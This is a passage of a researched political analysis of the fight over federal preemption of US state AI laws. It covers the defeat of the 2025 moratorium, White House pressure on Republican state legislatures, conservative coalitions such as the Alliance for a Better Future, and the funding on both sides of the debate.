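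The state attorneys general made a narrower complaint. Forty of them publicly opposed the moratorium, according to Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from California. The State of Tennessee warned in its release on their letter to Congress that the moratorium would remove state protections without replacing them with a workable federal framework, a concern that a strong federal law would meet. The Spokesman-Review reports that attorneys general from both parties, including Idaho's Republican Raúl Labrador, wrote to congressional leaders again during the later push for preemption.

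Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had a practical reason to object to the moratorium. The Texas legislature meets every two years, and it had just passed an AI-related child-protection law and adjourned when she heard about the proposal. If Congress suspended the law, Texas could not respond until 2027. But Paxton told Woolf that she wants Texas to remain a "light touch regulation state". Fourteen Texas state senators from both parties also wrote to Cruz and John Cornyn, Texas's US senators, asking them to oppose any federal preemption of state AI rules. They cited federalism and harm to Texans, according to Boondoggle's *The Bipartisan State Hatred of Trump's AI Preemption Push*.

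State opposition continued after Congress began to offer something in return for preemption. In *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*, MacKenzie reports for Americans for Responsible Innovation that more than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a 2026 letter against the Obernolte-Trahan draft. Louis Blessing, a Republican state senator from Ohio, led the letter with a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft put real duties on large developers, so these lawmakers were not objecting only to preemption without substantive federal rules.

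### Bannon, Hawley and the family-policy groups

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, talks mostly about jobs. He told Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, that fear of losing work to AI is a major reason for Trump's declining support among young voters. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's War Room podcast, told her that states should "throw sand in the gears" and impede AI companies as much as possible. Cruz complains that a patchwork of state laws slows AI developers down. Allen wants state laws for that reason, so he seems unlikely to accept any preemption bill.

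Hawley is easier to satisfy, in principle, because much of what he wants is federal law. He has proposed banning AI technology trade with China. In March 2026, after a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for making their products addictive, he called on Congress to ban AI chatbots for minors, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*.

The family-policy groups base their argument on the welfare of children. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies told Mitchell that the industry treats AI as fragile and in need of protection, when it is family life that is fragile. That argument does not require the protection to come from the states.

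Tim Estes, who founded a company that makes an AI product for children, claims that the populist, pro-family and national-security camps together make up more than 80% of Trump's base, but he cites no poll. Matsui cites a Gallup survey in which 79% of Republicans wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security. Someone who wants a single strict federal law could also give that answer, so the survey shows support for regulation but not specifically for state regulation.

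### How the Blackburn–Cruz compromise collapsed

In late June 2025 the moratorium looked likely to survive. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain, had cleared it more than once, and Cruz declared the issue "settled", according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* quoted Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank with technology-industry backing, as saying the clause had "a real shot".

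Republican resistance had started late, partly because some House members hadn't noticed the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she would have voted against the whole bill if she had known about it. In the Senate, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin rebelled early. The Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that favours a cautious approach, was preparing advertisements for Newsmax and Fox News streaming. The advertisements would remind conservatives that their own politicians, including Cruz, had warned about superhuman AI, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025).

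Cruz then agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee on a five-year preemption term with limited exemptions. Woolf reports that the deal collapsed after Bannon and others angrily contacted Blackburn's office. That night Bannon told the Wall Street Journal that "tech bros" could not go a decade without regulation, although the deal had already cut the term from ten years to five. Woolf does not mention Mike Davis, a lawyer allied with Trump who has also campaigned against preemption.

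Blackburn withdrew her support. In a statement quoted in RedState's *Republicans Split on Federal Government's AI Action Plan* (2025), she said the provision could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She also said states had to stay free to act until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and an online privacy framework. So even on the night she helped kill the moratorium, Blackburn accepted that federal law might eventually displace state law, but she wanted Congress to pass the protections first.

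She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, then offered the amendment that removed the clause. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbied on the issue, recalled that at around one in the morning, before the 99–1 vote, everyone realised "that the votes weren't there".

### What defeated the moratorium

Democrats and the independents who sit with them held 47 Senate seats, and an amendment fails on a tie, so they needed four Republicans to remove the clause. Hawley, Paul and Johnson made three. If no other Republican had defected, Blackburn's vote was the deciding one, which would explain why Cruz bargained with her and why Bannon's side pressured her office. However, Woolf names the three only as examples, and there may have been others.

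Democratic opposition was therefore necessary but not enough. The governors' letter gave Republican senators political cover, though none is on record as changing sides because of it. The broadband condition gave senators from rural states a separate reason to worry. Woolf's account doesn't mention broadband, which may have mattered less than child safety and states' rights.

Conservative campaigners also claim some of the credit. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a think tank on the populist right, belonged to a group of conservative policy specialists who used the messaging app Signal to organise against the moratorium. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, he credits a cross-party coalition with the victory and gives the Signal group "a non-trivial role". He was announcing the group's successor organisation, so he had a motive to rate the group highly, and he doesn't say which senators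 its members persuaded. The pressure on Blackburn is better evidence, because Woolf places it between the deal and its collapse.

Neither Littlejohn nor Woolf names Schweppe, who was at the FTC throughout.

### White House pressure on Republican states

After failing in Congress, the White House turned to Republican state legislators. Its Office of Intergovernmental Affairs opposed Utah's AI bill in a letter to state officials. White House officials then spoke to legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee, according to Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules*.

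A phone call on the morning of 7 April 2026 led to an amendment deleting parts of a bill by Ken Yager, a Republican state senator in Tennessee. Yager assured a committee that day that the bill now covered "Only chatbots". Tanya Storer's bill in Nebraska was narrowed in the same way. Both bills had originally resembled the transparency laws of California and New York. One Republican legislator complained to Axios about interference by "unelected bureaucrats". A White House official said the administration wanted partners who would help carry out the president's framework.

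In both states, the duties on developers of the most advanced models disappeared and the rules on chatbots survived. Family-policy groups could accept that outcome, but anyone worried about catastrophic risk got very little. The pattern has exceptions, because the Utah bill also protected children. In *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend*, Mitchell (2026) counts Utah and Florida as states where the White House tried to block child-safety restrictions on AI.

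### Blackburn's package and the price of preemption

By mid-2026 Blackburn was herself negotiating a preemption package with the White House. It would have overridden some state AI laws in exchange for the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, which targets unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. Her spokesperson told Axios that the package was not "blanket pre-emption" (*White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws*). Other senators were leading the main talks by September, and no such package had become law by December.

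This follows from the condition she set in 2025, though it looks like a reversal. She had also been working on a single federal rulebook since at least January 2026, and told Mitchell that Trump had asked her to introduce it. Estes thought everyone in Trump's coalition except the technology donors could support it.

The organised family-policy groups take a similar position. Littlejohn's circle met in September 2025 and agreed on the slogan "no preemption without protection", meaning that Congress could override state laws only if it passed strong protections of its own. Estes and Littlejohn then helped turn the circle into the Alliance for a Better Future, which launched on 23 March 2026. In the launch release, its chief executive, Janet Kelly, attacked companies for seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty", according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026).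 Yet she told The Daily Signal that the White House framework was "an excellent start", though it would have stopped states from regulating how companies build models.

This part of the coalition opposes the terms of preemption more than preemption itself. The governors' letter goes further, as does Allen, who wants to obstruct the companies. The coalition would probably split if Congress offered a strong child-safety law in exchange for overriding state rules on frontier models.

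### What Schweppe and his group did

The American Principles Project belongs to the Alliance for a Better Future. Mitchell reports that Littlejohn chairs the alliance's policy council, which includes people from nine organisations, among them the Family Policy Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Her article first listed the Heritage Foundation as a member. The Daily Signal later corrected this but kept the American Principles Project on the list. This documented cooperation began about a month after Schweppe returned to the group. Neither Mitchell nor Axios says who represents the group on the council.

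Building such coalitions used to be part of Schweppe's job. According to his 2018 staff profile, he advanced the group's priorities by "working with allied groups and with federal and state lawmakers". He plausibly does the same on AI, but an eight-year-old job description is weak evidence of it. His endorsement of the CHATBOT Act appeared beside 14 others, which shows that the endorsers agreed on the bill but doesn't show that they planned anything together. The letter on the FTC's budget was a joint effort but did not concern AI.

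No public record appears to show Schweppe testifying on preemption, signing a letter about it, or working on it with Bannon, Hawley, Paxton or any governor or attorney general. His group may have had some influence through the Alliance, which The Daily Signal reported had held 15 meetings on Capitol Hill soon after its launch. The Family Policy Alliance (2026) announced a partnership with the Alliance to supply its state councils with policy frameworks and advocacy tools. The FRONTIER Act, introduced four months after the Alliance's launch, includes a broad exemption for laws protecting minors, which is the kind of term these groups wanted. But no one has shown that they were responsible for it, and Democrats and consumer groups were also asking for changes.

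### Outside money

Supporters of preemption often say that outsiders are paying for the conservative revolt. Sacks has complained of "propaganda money". Fortune (2025) traces the funding he meant largely to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their donations and often worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

The charge has a basis in some states. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, two non-profits with ties to left-leaning donors, spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). Encode AI also gave $10,000 to Utah legislator Doug Fiefia's campaign days before he introduced a bill it supported. The timing suggests coordination, but it doesn't show that the money changed his mind, since advocacy groups commonly give to politicians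 who already agree with them, and Fiefia was still promoting the idea in December.

The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* makes a broader accusation about Humans First, a group that two Center for AI Safety employees incorporated and Allen joined as a co-founder. The article is hostile throughout but concedes that Bannon's scepticism about AI may well be genuine and that the organisers did not create it.

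The largest known sum came from Public First Action, which Anthropic helps fund. In July 2026 it announced a $15 million project to build Republican support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises Public First Action for using a type of non-profit that can hide its donors. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, names its own donors but finances Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) links the two sides' spending to the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

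No documented payment links any of these funders to Schweppe or the American Principles Project, and neither the Examiner nor The Dossier mentions him or the group. The Alliance for a Better Future, which planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026, is harder to judge because Axios's and Mitchell's coverage of its launch doesn't identify its funders.
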